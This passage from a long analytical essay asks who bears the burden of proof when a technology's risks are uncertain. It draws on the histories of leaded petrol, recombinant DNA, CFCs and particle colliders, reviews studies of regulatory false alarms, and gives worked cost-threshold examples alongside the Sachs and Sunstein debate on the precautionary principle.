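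Recombinant DNA fits a legal explanation least well, because biologists stopped the experiments in 1974 when no law required them to. Legal power was also not enough by itself. In 1972 the EPA decided that the Clean Air Act let it restrict leaded petrol without irrefutable evidence of harm. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official who wrote the proposed restrictions then had trouble finding scientists willing to support them publicly.

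**Control of the evidence** helped protect leaded petrol for decades, and the laboratories supplied much of the evidence about their own colliders. CFC makers lacked this control because other scientists could sample the air. By late 1975 a government physicist had used balloons to show that CFC levels began to fall above about 9 miles, at the rate the theory predicted. Recombinant DNA again fits this explanation worst. Biologists and their main funder held most of the evidence and had good reasons to presume safety, but they presumed danger. Control of the evidence seems to affect how long a presumption lasts more than which side it starts on.

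Some critics thought the biologists voiced their doubts freely until Congress threatened to regulate them, and then stopped airing them out of self-interest. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played a part, but they point out that the Atomic Energy Commission also funded and regulated research, and scientists still kept arguing about nuclear power. They think the main difference was that biologists could contain accidents and test their estimates of risk. For nuclear power, a 1975 study put the chance of the worst plausible reactor accident at one in a billion per reactor per year, which nobody could check by experiment. This difference explains why the biologists' restrictions were lifted better than it explains why they were imposed, although the prospect of containment did make it easier to accept rules at Asilomar.

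Cheap substitutes explain the CFC case well. The same government, with the same evidence, banned most sprays, which had such substitutes, and left refrigerators alone, which did not. Morone and Woodhouse describe other threats to the ozone layer. In 1971 Congress refused to fund an American supersonic airliner, partly because its exhaust might destroy ozone, though cost and sonic booms also counted against it. By 1977 one scientist was arguing that nitrogen fertiliser could be the main long-term threat to ozone, but no country restricted fertiliser for that reason. The feared harm was similar in each case, but people could give up a spray can or an unbuilt airliner much more easily than fertiliser.

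A substitute may be missing only because nobody has had to look for one. Alice Hamilton gave the 1925 conference an example from the First World War, when British factories coated aeroplanes with a varnish containing tetrachlorethane. It poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12 of them. Members of Parliament asked about every death, and in 1917, when the country badly needed aircraft, the government announced that its chemists had found a replacement.

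Recombinant DNA is the worst fit for this explanation too, because nothing else could do what gene splicing did. But biologists could postpone some experiments for a few months without losing much. The losses from stopping, including those from a temporary pause, therefore explain more than the availability of substitutes alone.

It also matters whether the practitioners themselves raise the alarm, because they understand the work and can stop it without anyone's permission. This is the best explanation for the biologists' pause. It fits the Trinity test worst. Edward Teller raised the fear of igniting the air while he was helping to design nuclear weapons, but his colleagues, who were at war and had a calculation that satisfied most of them, still went ahead. An insider's warning may also achieve little if somebody else decides whether the work continues. A Boeing scientist gave the first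 warning about supersonic airliners and ozone in an internal report that the company did not mean to publish. The report influenced the debate only after a congressman who opposed the project obtained it.

Finally, fear of a **large and irreversible** harm did not reliably lead people to presume hazard. The bomb test and the colliders involved the largest conceivable harm, yet the experimenters still had the benefit of the doubt. Physicists had good reason to say that the probability was tiny. But the Brookhaven panel was at first comfortable with a bound of 1 in 10,000, so the size of the harm evidently had little influence on how much assurance it wanted.

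The starting presumption seems to have depended mostly on who could stop the activity and how much they would lose by stopping. The biologists could stop without losing much, and they did. The makers of leaded petrol could also have stopped, but they expected to earn tens of millions of dollars a year from it. In 1974 no federal agency had general authority over CFCs, and nobody outside the laboratories could easily stop a collider.

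### How people described the hazard

At the 1925 conference, David Edsall treated leaded petrol as lead, while Robert Kehoe treated it as a dilute new product. Both descriptions were accurate, but they led to opposite conclusions.

The companies understood that the name mattered. Rosner and Markowitz found letters from 1923 and 1924 in which a chemist at the Bureau of Mines questioned the Bureau's use of the trade name "ethyl". A superintendent replied that the Bureau was avoiding "lead" in case its letters reached the newspapers, because the word was "apt to prejudice somewhat against its use". Kovarik notes that the trade name also made the product easy to confuse with ethyl alcohol, a rival fuel additive.

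Calling the product lead did not always count against it, though. Francis Patterson, an industrial health official from Pennsylvania, told the conference that tetraethyl lead was "just a question of lead itself". He meant that it was one more lead trade among hundreds, and that anyone who banned it should also ban storage batteries and lead paint. But batteries kept most of their lead enclosed, while cars would spread it through every street. Patterson expected street cleaners to wash the dust in New York into the rivers. His argument shows how familiarity can make a known danger seem acceptable.

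A new technology has no record of either harm or safety, so calling it new helps whichever side already has the presumption. Kehoe treated the lack of a record as a reason to allow leaded petrol, while the biologists treated it as a reason to postpone their experiments.

People could likewise describe an organism with spliced DNA as unprecedented or, like David Baltimore, as something nature had been making for aeons. They could describe a RHIC collision as the first of its kind on Earth or as a common cosmic-ray event. A comparison with nature is useful if it is close enough in the respects that matter. The first comparison between RHIC collisions and cosmic rays hitting the Moon was not close enough, because it ignored how fast any strangelets would be moving. The claim that nature already does something therefore needs testing, and it should not determine who bears the burden of proof.

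American regulators later wrote such descriptions into their rules. *Normalizing Novelty* (Levidow and Carr, 2000) examines how the EPA regulated genetically modified organisms. Generally, molecular biologists emphasised how familiar these organisms were, while ecologists emphasised how new and unpredictable they were. In 1986 the White House science office told agencies to treat modified organisms like their ordinary counterparts unless they had specified new characteristics. The only grounds it gave for extra controls were that an organism had disease-causing characteristics or was "intergeneric", meaning it combined genetic material from different genera.

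How an organism was classified thus helped determine whether its developer had to supply more evidence. The EPA proposed to regulate all intergeneric microbes, but biologists could not always say where one genus ended and another began. The Department of Agriculture used the disease criterion to regulate all modified plants as possible plant pests, then exempted many on request. These labels gave officials a workable rule but only a rough guide to danger, since moving a harmless gene between genera could trigger a review while a riskier change within a genus might not.

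### Industry, law and timing

Historians of leaded petrol mostly emphasise the power of industry, as did some people at the time. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from April 1925 in which Henderson asked whether the government would follow scientific experts or let commercial interests put profit first. Industry had the money to do the research and some control over what the Bureau of Mines published. Industry also did much to keep CFCs in refrigerators. When the EPA proposed limits on CFC production in 1980, it received about 2,000 formal complaints, many from a coalition of some 500 companies.

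But companies did not have to persuade everyone. Rosner and Markowitz found that most public health professionals thought it unfair to ban leaded petrol without definite proof of danger. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who secretly advised Ethyl, wrote privately that lead was undesirable in the body but that progress could not continue if governments banned every such hazard. He was paid for his advice, but the letter suggests that he also believed this. Industry power also does not explain why the government banned CFC sprays over DuPont's objections, or why colliders, which had no comparable industry behind them, were still presumed safe.

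Legal culture is another possible explanation. According to the research that Levidow and Carr review, American regulators have to publish detailed rules, justify them scientifically and defend them against challenges, while British regulators rely more on informal negotiation with the companies they regulate. This may help explain why countries treated CFC sprays differently, though their commercial interests differed too. It cannot explain why American officials presumed leaded petrol was safe in 1925 and restricted it in 1973, unless the legal culture had changed.

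The presumption had changed to some extent. Chemical Engineering and News reported that innovators increasingly had to show that their products were harmless. Henderson had already argued for this privately in the 1920s, writing that the authorities used to wait until a substance had killed several people, and that in future they should require proof of harmlessness first. By the 1970s this view had much more public support and several new laws behind it.

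Public concern did not settle every case. Environmental Law Reporter's *1974 Developments Underscore Need for Altered Standard of Proof in Public Health* discusses the Reserve Mining Company, whose waste had put asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior. Schools around Duluth were installing filters to remove the fibres from their drinking water, while an appeals court insisted on also considering the company's economic hardship. The EPA, which began proceedings against the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in early 1971, also struggled with the standard of proof. The colliders also count against an explanation based on timing, since physicists kept the benefit of the doubt long after the environmental laws of the 1970s.

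Morone and Woodhouse compared five kinds of risk and found sensible strategies behind many of the decisions, such as starting cautiously and relaxing the rules as test results came in. They deliberately left out lobbying, party politics and the media, so their comparison is a weak test of whether industry power mattered more than the nature of the risk.

### What four cases cannot establish

With only four cases, an explanation can fit by luck. Suppose each of the six explanations predicted "safety" or "hazard" at random for each case. Any one would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, and the chance that at least one did would be 1 − (15/16)^6, or about a third. The explanation based on the cost of stopping was also revised after it failed to fit, which made a good fit easier to achieve. It needs testing on disputes that were not used to develop it.

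Recombinant DNA is also the only case that began with a presumption of hazard, so almost anything unusual about it could appear to be the cause of that presumption. The researchers themselves raised the alarm, no product was on sale, and the same public agency funded both the experiments and much of the safety research. Four cases are too few to separate these influences. The cases are also not fully independent. The biologists' letter and the first paper on CFCs and ozone appeared within weeks of each other in 1974, and the same public concerns could have influenced both.

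Comparisons within a single dispute are better evidence because more of the circumstances stay the same. Sprays and refrigerators used the same chemicals, and the same agencies considered them under the same laws. The government still treated them differently, which is the best evidence here that the cost of stopping matters, but it comes from one country and one decade.

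## Did the presumption decide the outcome?

The side that holds the presumption has an advantage in argument, but events might have gone the same way without it. One way to test this is to imagine that the other side had held the presumption, with everyone's knowledge and goals unchanged. Nobody can run this experiment, so any probability assigned to its result is a rough judgment.

The effect of a presumption of hazard would also have depended on who enforced it and how much evidence they required to overturn it. It would have had no effect if nobody enforced it, and very little if a single small study was enough to overturn it.

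### Leaded petrol

The presumption probably mattered most in this case, because the evidence in January 1926 was too weak to overturn a presumption of either safety or danger. The government's committee had no good grounds either to prohibit the fuel or to declare it safe.

It is less clear that anyone could have kept leaded petrol off the market. The Public Health Service had no power over interstate sales, so a national ban would have required an act of Congress. A dispute over arsenic on fruit at about the same time suggests how Congress might have responded. Morone and Woodhouse recount that American apples poisoned a British family in 1925 and Britain threatened to stop importing American produce. American shippers soon took steps to limit arsenic on exported fruit, but residues on fruit sold at home stayed above the British limit because farmers had so much influence in Congress. General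 Motors, du Pont and Standard Oil would have been formidable opponents in Congress too.

The threat of losing a large market worked faster than legislation, and the same threat could have worked against leaded petrol. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had already banned it, and Ethyl had suspended sales. If the committee had advised keeping the fuel off sale during several years of public research, Ethyl would have found it awkward to resume sales at once. The Public Health Service could also have sent the states a model ban instead of the model safety rules it proposed.

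The presumption may not have decided the outcome, mainly because Robert Kehoe would probably still have done much of the research. By the early 1930s, his studies of apparently healthy men might have persuaded officials that the makers of leaded petrol had met their burden of proof, since Clair Patterson did not challenge his idea of a "normal" level of lead in the body until the 1960s. If officials had set a low standard of proof, a presumption of hazard might have delayed the fuel by only a few years.

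A national ban in 1925 had perhaps a 20 percent chance. But a presumption of hazard would have had perhaps a 60 percent chance of keeping leaded gasoline out of much of the country for a decade or more. In that case, refiners would have had a reason to invest in other ways of preventing engine knock, and far fewer children would have grown up breathing lead.

### Recombinant DNA

If biologists had presumed that gene splicing was safe, Paul Berg would probably have put his tumour-virus DNA into bacteria in the early 1970s. Later evidence suggests nobody would have fallen ill. In one study that Morone and Woodhouse describe, researchers repeatedly tested the stools of 64 people who took only standard precautions when working with *E. coli* K-12, and did not find the strain once in two years.

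The restrictions therefore seem to have changed little about laboratory research except its timing. Researchers made human insulin while the strict rules were in force, and by spring 1982 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) no longer had a category of prohibited experiments. There is perhaps a 90 percent chance that laboratory biology would have reached much the same point by the mid-1980s under either presumption.

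The effect may have lasted longer in agriculture. NIH's original rules prohibited the deliberate release of modified organisms, and in 1984 a federal judge delayed an outdoor test of one designed to protect crops from frost. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Science versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, Henry Miller and Gregory Conko complain that regulators later demanded long reviews of gene-spliced crops while exempting most others. Breeders had marketed about 2,250 plant varieties bred from mutants without needing formal approval for any of them. They had made many of the mutants by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals that alter DNA at random. Miller and Conko say American rules made field trials of gene-spliced plants 10 to 20 times as expensive as trials of nearly identical plants bred in older ways.

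The institute campaigns for free markets, so its cost figures need some caution, but the difference in treatment is hard to justify by risk alone. It is unclear how much of that difference goes back to the biologists' decision in 1974. Regulators might have singled out gene-spliced crops anyway, since many people dislike the idea of altering food.

### CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol

American regulators banned most CFC sprays ten years before they had reliable measurements of ozone loss. But customers and manufacturers were already switching to alternatives, so the ban only sped up and completed the change.

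Europe can be compared with the United States because governments there had the same evidence. According to Morone and Woodhouse, Denmark and Norway soon followed Sweden in banning CFC sprays, but most European countries did not. The comparison is imperfect, since European producers had gained sales from the American ban and had more reason to oppose one of their own. Still, there is perhaps a 75 percent chance that Americans would have used far more CFCs in sprays during the 1980s if their regulators had insisted on measured harm.

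The ozone layer benefited less than the change in American habits suggests. By the time Morone and Woodhouse were writing, shortly before the Montreal Protocol, worldwide releases of ozone-depleting chemicals had returned to their earlier peak. They describe the spray ban as a way to gain time for research.

The 1987 treaty depended much less on the presumption. Governments signed it before they knew that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but an international panel established this just six months later. If governments had waited for that evidence, they would probably have agreed to cuts in 1988 or 1989. A worldwide phase-out would very likely still have followed, since DuPont announced its own phase-out within weeks of the panel's report.

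The more harmful choice was probably to keep presuming in the early 1980s that refrigerants and foams were safe. If companies had needed to justify these uses from 1980, DuPont would have had a reason to continue its research on substitutes. It later said it could introduce them in about five years, so they might have been on sale before anyone discovered the ozone hole. But the United States accounted for only about a third of world emissions, so other countries would have had to switch too.

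### Colliders

The demand for reassurance changed the analysis considerably at Brookhaven and CERN, but neither laboratory cancelled its experiment. The Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions of its bounds, and CERN added an argument based on dead stars.

If the laboratories had needed permission from a government that accepted the judgment of most physicists, they would almost certainly have received it. The government might have refused if it had adopted Adrian Kent's limit of about 10^-15 per year on the risk of destroying the world and had counted only evidence from nature. Even Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's later bound of 10^-12 per year was a thousand times too high to meet that limit. The standard of proof therefore mattered more than which side had to meet it. The Earth would almost certainly have survived under either standard, so a stricter one would mainly have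 prevented some discoveries in physics.

Reversing the presumption would probably not have stopped the Trinity test, because the people building the bomb would still have judged whether the test was safe.

### Fourteen late lessons

Larger collections of cases might show how often an early presumption matters. The best known is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, which covers 14 hazards including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators did about it. The gap between warning and action was often long. The first clear warning about asbestos, for example, dates from 1898.

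According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, contributors were supposed to judge decisions in the "spirit of the times" and not with hindsight. The instruction is sensible, but the editors had already used hindsight to choose hazards that turned out to be real. The cases are good evidence that delay can be very expensive, but earlier restrictions will nearly always look wise in a collection chosen this way.

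The editors did look for examples of unnecessary precautions. They invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they considered suitable. They returned to the problem in a second volume, published in 2013, which also covered leaded petrol.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Most of the cases came from a few works, several of them by critics of regulation.

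Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if it passed two tests. A government had to have acted against a suspected risk, and scientists had to have concluded later, with at least "high confidence", that the risk was not real. They defined high confidence as 67 to 95 percent. To apply the second test, they relied on international scientific reviews where possible, then on national reviews, and otherwise on individual studies. They classified the cases as follows:

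| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not do so in people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and was slow to allow other irradiated foods. The other two false positives were responses to disease rather than restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn planting because it expected a plant disease to destroy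 much of the crop, and in 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

In the flu campaign, much depended on which risk people had in mind. A new strain resembling the 1918 pandemic virus had infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, which would have been a conditional default. The director of the Center for Disease Control rejected the idea because distribution would take too long, and President Gerald Ford said he wanted to "gamble on the side of caution".

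About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign that December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The flu epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner count the campaign as too much caution about flu, whereas Miller and Conko use it as an example of a regulator approving a harmful product. Both descriptions are reasonable. Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid them all.

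Hansen and Tickner concluded that false positives are "few and far between", but their figures do not establish this. They accepted 4 of 88 complaints, which does not measure the share of precautions that proved unnecessary. Estimating that share would require a representative sample of restrictions. The review is better evidence that well-known critics of regulation had compiled unreliable lists. Even those lists contained one false positive for every seven real risks.

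The classification also made false positives hard to find, because harmlessness is difficult to show. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A harmless chemical could therefore stay in the "jury is still out" group indefinitely. That group includes genetically modified organisms, which Miller and Conko consider one of the clearest examples of excessive caution.

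*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox thought its criteria could classify nonexistent risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Some of the classifications look odd. The list classifies monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk, but leaves open the link between mad cow disease and the human disease it is thought to cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

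The recombinant DNA rules are not on the list, although those for ordinary animal genes could well qualify.

### Restrictions that leave no trace

Critics of precaution also attribute the shortage of false positives to the fact that needless restrictions are hard to see. People injured by a product can testify to Congress, but people who would have benefited from an abandoned product usually do not know that it was possible. Writing for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Miller and Conko quote Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, who told the Senate in 1974 that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency's failure to approve a drug. Hearings about drugs it had approved, he said, were too numerous to count. Companies seldom complain in public either, because they will need the agency's approval again.

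The European Environment Agency made almost the opposite claim in 2001: the costs of prevention are usually tangible and easy to assign, while the costs of failing to act are less tangible and arrive later. Each claim fits a different kind of restriction. The makers of a product already on sale can count their losses when a government bans it, and DuPont did so loudly in the 1970s. But nobody knows exactly what is lost when a government stops something that does not yet exist. The losses from the recombinant DNA rules were mostly of this second kind, so they are easy to underestimate.

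The harms of regulation are easy to exaggerate, since a critic can imagine any number of lost cures. Miller and Conko cite research suggesting that every $7.25 million of regulatory cost leads to one additional death, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. But illness caused by an unregulated product also makes people poorer, so the same reasoning can support regulation.

Researchers could roughly estimate the cost of delaying food irradiation. A Department of Agriculture analysis suggested that irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner thought consumers had lost little from the delay, because better hygiene could prevent the same illnesses. But hygiene evidently had not prevented all of them, since one estimate from 1993 put American losses from food poisoning at up to $5.3 billion a year.

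Hansen and Tickner also argue that a mistaken restriction can encourage innovation. Cheap saccharin, for example, had discouraged companies from developing other sweeteners. This may reduce the harm from such a restriction, but only where a substitute is possible. Their stronger point is that people can often correct excessive regulation quickly. That was broadly true of recombinant DNA, where the researchers wanted the rules relaxed and could supply the evidence. Correction is less likely when a product's maker has given up and stopped paying for tests.

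### Does the first decision matter if people can correct it?

Morone and Woodhouse's study of five kinds of risk suggests that the first decision matters less than what people do afterwards. They recommend first taking cautious steps to protect against the worst outcomes, then testing the most important uncertainties and watching for mistakes, and finally tightening or relaxing the rules as the evidence changes. They see the burden of proof as one part of the initial caution, and think the recombinant DNA rules came closest to following the whole process.

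American regulators approached both recombinant DNA and nuclear power cautiously at first, but they later relaxed the rules for recombinant DNA and tightened those for reactors. Morone and Woodhouse argue that the difference lay in how easily people could contain and test the risks. If they are right, the initial presumption did not determine where either set of rules ended up.

People can also correct a presumption of safety, as they did with pesticides. Soon after farmers began using arsenic-based insecticides in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists confirmed the problem by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying it as usual. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming, and orchard owners quickly complied. Correcting the presumption took much longer for DDT because the damage took longer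 to appear.

The main difficulty for this argument is leaded petrol, which was not one of the five risks that Morone and Woodhouse studied. It was arguably a catastrophe that the United States did not avoid. It also shows that the first decision can affect whether any correction follows, since the government left further research to the industry once the committee found no grounds for a ban. Orchard owners who sprayed pesticides had a reason to notice harm to bees, because they needed them to pollinate their trees. The companies that sold leaded petrol had no comparable reason to look for small losses of intelligence in children.

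## How should a default be chosen when the evidence is missing?

In the four disputes, the presumption mostly depended on who could stop the activity and what they would lose by stopping it. People can also choose a presumption deliberately by comparing the likely loss from each mistake, which in its simplest form takes one line of algebra.

### A threshold for restricting

Suppose that a technology has probability p of being harmful, that the harm would cost L, and that a restriction would prevent it at a cost of C. Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. With it, people pay C whether or not the technology is harmful. The restriction is therefore better on average if pL is greater than C, or

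p > C/L.

Suppose a factory solvent may cause liver disease. Replacing it would cost $20 million, and the disease would cost $400 million if the solvent does cause it. Restriction is then justified if the probability of harm is above 20/400, or 5 percent. If toxicologists think there is a 10 percent chance that the solvent is harmful, the expected loss from leaving it in use is $40 million, so regulators should restrict it even though it is probably harmless. If replacing it would cost $300 million, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and the same evidence would justify leaving it in use. A difference in replacement cost is therefore a good reason to treat spray cans and refrigerators differently, even when they contain the same chemical.

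The rule can also be used to check whether a standard of proof is appropriate. A regulator who must show that harm is more likely than not is using a 50 percent threshold, which is correct only if L is twice C. For the solvent that is cheap to replace, that regulator would accept a 40 percent chance of losing $400 million to save $20 million.

### What the threshold leaves out

Experts may disagree about p, but this affects the decision only if their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Estimates of 6 to 30 percent for the solvent would all justify restricting it, so the disagreement matters only with a wider range, such as 1 to 20 percent. A regulator who finds 1 and 20 percent equally credible can average them, get 10.5 percent and restrict the solvent, but a colleague who trusts only the lower figure will use the same rule to leave it alone. Any estimate should also allow for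 mistakes in the reasoning behind it, as Ord and colleagues' formula does for colliders. However, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) warn in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* that people tend to overreact when a probability is unclear.

C is also easy to underestimate, because it should include every benefit that people give up, such as the health of patients who go without a medicine. It should also include any harm the replacement may cause. If regulators expect the substitute solvent to cause $30 million worth of injuries, the full cost of the restriction is $50 million. The threshold is then 12.5 percent, so a 10 percent chance of liver disease no longer justifies the change.

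Regulators can often limit exposure instead of choosing between a ban and unrestricted use. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a National Academy of Engineering volume, argues that a reduction is usually easier to justify than a ban, because users give up their most valuable uses last. Small errors also matter less when regulators can adjust a limit. If they make a well-chosen limit slightly too strict, the improvement in health will offset most of the extra cost. The chapter cautions that this may not hold for biotechnology or climate change.

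Finally, the rule compares two permanent decisions, but in practice a regulator who keeps a product off the market can usually allow it next year. The regulator cannot undo the damage if the product is allowed and poisons an aquifer. Delay is therefore valuable if someone can learn more about the hazard in the meantime.

### What a delay can buy

A hypothetical new pesticide would bring farmers $100 million in benefits but has a 10 percent chance of also doing $600 million of irreversible damage to groundwater soon after sales begin. The threshold for a permanent ban is 100/600, or about 17 percent, so under the simple rule the pesticide should be allowed. Its expected net benefit is 100 − (0.1 × 600), or $40 million.

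Now suppose regulators can hold the pesticide back for two years while scientists test it. The delay costs $10 million and the test costs $5 million. If the test is perfect, there is a 90 percent chance that farmers get their $100 million and a 10 percent chance that regulators ban the pesticide and avoid the damage. The expected benefit is $90 million minus $15 million in costs, or $75 million. A temporary restriction is therefore worthwhile even though the risk is too small to justify a permanent one.

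Real tests make mistakes. The table shows how the result changes if regulators ban the pesticide whenever a test finds harm and allow it otherwise:

| Decision | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Ban the pesticide permanently | $0 |
| Allow it now | $40 million |
| Wait for a perfect test | $75 million |
| Wait for a test that detects 80% of real harms, with 10% false alarms | $56 million |
| Wait for a test that detects 20% of real harms, with 5% false alarms | $30.5 million |
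| Wait two years without a test, then allow it | $30 million |

Delaying for the weak test is worse than not delaying. The test would miss most real harms, so regulators would learn little from a reassuring result. If no test is available, the delay costs $10 million and regulators learn nothing from it. They should then decide as if the decision were permanent, unless they expect useful evidence from another source.

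A test can also lead regulators to allow a product they would otherwise ban. If the chance of damage were 20 percent, the simple rule would keep the pesticide off the market, and the benefit would be zero. Waiting for a perfect test would yield 0.8 × 100 − 15, or $65 million.

Sales don't always have to stop during the test. Suppose the damage built up evenly over twenty years and ended when sales ended. Two years of sales could do $60 million of damage, so with a probability of 10 percent, the expected damage would be $6 million. That is less than the $10 million cost of the delay, so farmers should use the pesticide while scientists test it. The case for stopping first is strongest when the harm is quick or irreversible. Some harms can also be detected only through use, such as a side effect that appears in one patient in 100,000.

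Page proposed a framework of this kind in 1981 for the Toxic Substances Control Act. It combined what regulators already knew with the qualities of the available test and the costs and benefits of each option. He designed it for tests with low statistical power and for what he called "zero-infinity" dilemmas, in which the probability of harm is tiny but the possible loss is enormous. Because regulators would rarely have all the numbers, he also suggested rules of thumb.

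### Hidden harms and visible benefits

Page's best-known rule of thumb comes from his 1978 article on toxic chemicals. The makers and users of a chemical benefit from it at once, and its sales give a rough idea of what those benefits are worth. The harms may take decades to appear and often fall on people who never bought the product. Someone who waits for evidence from both sides will therefore hear about the benefits first.

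Page thought showing "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety could be enough where C/L is small. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, he had in mind products such as food colourings and CFC propellants, which people could easily do without or replace.

The chapter identifies three assumptions behind this conclusion. False negatives must do far more harm than false positives, the restrictions must not use up resources that could do more good elsewhere, and regulators must be able to remove the hazard without creating a serious new one. These assumptions are reasonable for a food colouring, but much less so for chlorine in drinking water, which prevents infections and also forms by-products that may cause cancer. Page makes a good case for cheap restrictions on replaceable products, but not for presuming that every chemical is hazardous.

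### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot just estimate p and leave politicians to decide what to do about it, as the threshold seems to allow. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said we would want much more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

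Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people act on them. This is often good advice, particularly when different people will use the same result for different purposes. But Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability must accept that the figure is right.

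Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument around 2000, showed that such judgments also come earlier in research. She discussed a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. The statistician who later calculates a probability has to start from one of the pathologists' counts.

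*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) quotes Douglas's comparison between a hospital emergency room and a criminal court. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid sending home someone having a heart attack, while courts, as Justice Harlan had noted, would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Douglas thought scientists should consider the consequences of their errors, as everyone else does.

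A critic could fairly object that nobody elected the pathologists. If they quietly adjust their counts to protect the public or a manufacturer, other people can't tell what they have done. They can reduce this problem by publishing results with the doubtful slides counted both ways. To help decide where action is needed, the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science* similarly recommends that researchers try to establish how large a hazard could be.

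### The case for a strong precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting under uncertainty. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted, contains a weak version. Under it, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. This version permits early action but doesn't assign the burden of proof.

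Sachs defends a strong version of the precautionary principle. He argues that when a product or activity poses a serious threat, some regulation should apply by default, even if scientists do not fully understand the danger. Anyone who wants to proceed must overcome that default. He distinguishes his version from the Wingspread Statement, a well-known 1998 formulation by scientists and campaigners, which does not require the threat to be serious.

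Under Sachs's proposal, the legislature sets the standard of proof. It could ask a company to show that a product's benefits exceed its costs or that the product meets a safety limit, but the company would not have to prove that the product carries no risk. The default could be a warning label or a restriction on certain uses instead of a ban. American pesticide makers already work under a rule of this kind, and the EPA may require more than 100 studies and tests before it approves a product.

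His main argument is that requiring the government to prove harm can give a company an incentive to practice what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "strategic ignorance". Under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act, companies had to tell the EPA about a new chemical before making it, but had to submit only the safety data they already had or could readily obtain. About 85 percent of their notices contained no health or safety data. The European Union's 2006 "no data, no market" rule instead requires basic toxicity data for any chemical that a company makes or imports at ten tonnes or more a year.

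He accepts that the principle has limits. An epidemic has no proponent who could bear the burden of proof. Government reviews are slow and expensive, and he sees no need for them when people knowingly accept a risk and can sue if something goes wrong, as with surgery or chainsaws.

Europeans still disagree about how much evidence should trigger a restriction. ChemSec's *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026) describes two approaches. Under the first, regulators presume that the most harmful substances, such as those that cause cancer, pose a risk because of their properties. Under the second, they estimate people's exposure in each use before deciding, and restrict the substance only if exposure would exceed a safe level. The first approach is quicker and needs less data, but it can prohibit a use in which almost nobody is exposed.

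### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks, so it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Long drug trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good ones from them. Ground-level ozone damages people's lungs but also blocks some of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

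His example of arsenic in American drinking water shows how hard the choice can be. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. Each life saved could therefore cost anywhere from about $2 million to more than $40 million. The head of the EPA also worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, leaving people to dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

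Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay attention to a new or vivid danger, and they dislike losing what they have more than missing a possible gain. He does not object to weak versions of the principle, and suggests that governments match their response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

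Sachs replies that Sunstein attacks an extreme version of the strong precautionary principle that few people hold. His objection is partly fair. Sunstein defines it as requiring regulation of any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, although he adds that the risk must be scientifically plausible. Sachs's own version covers only serious threats and lets legislators weigh costs.

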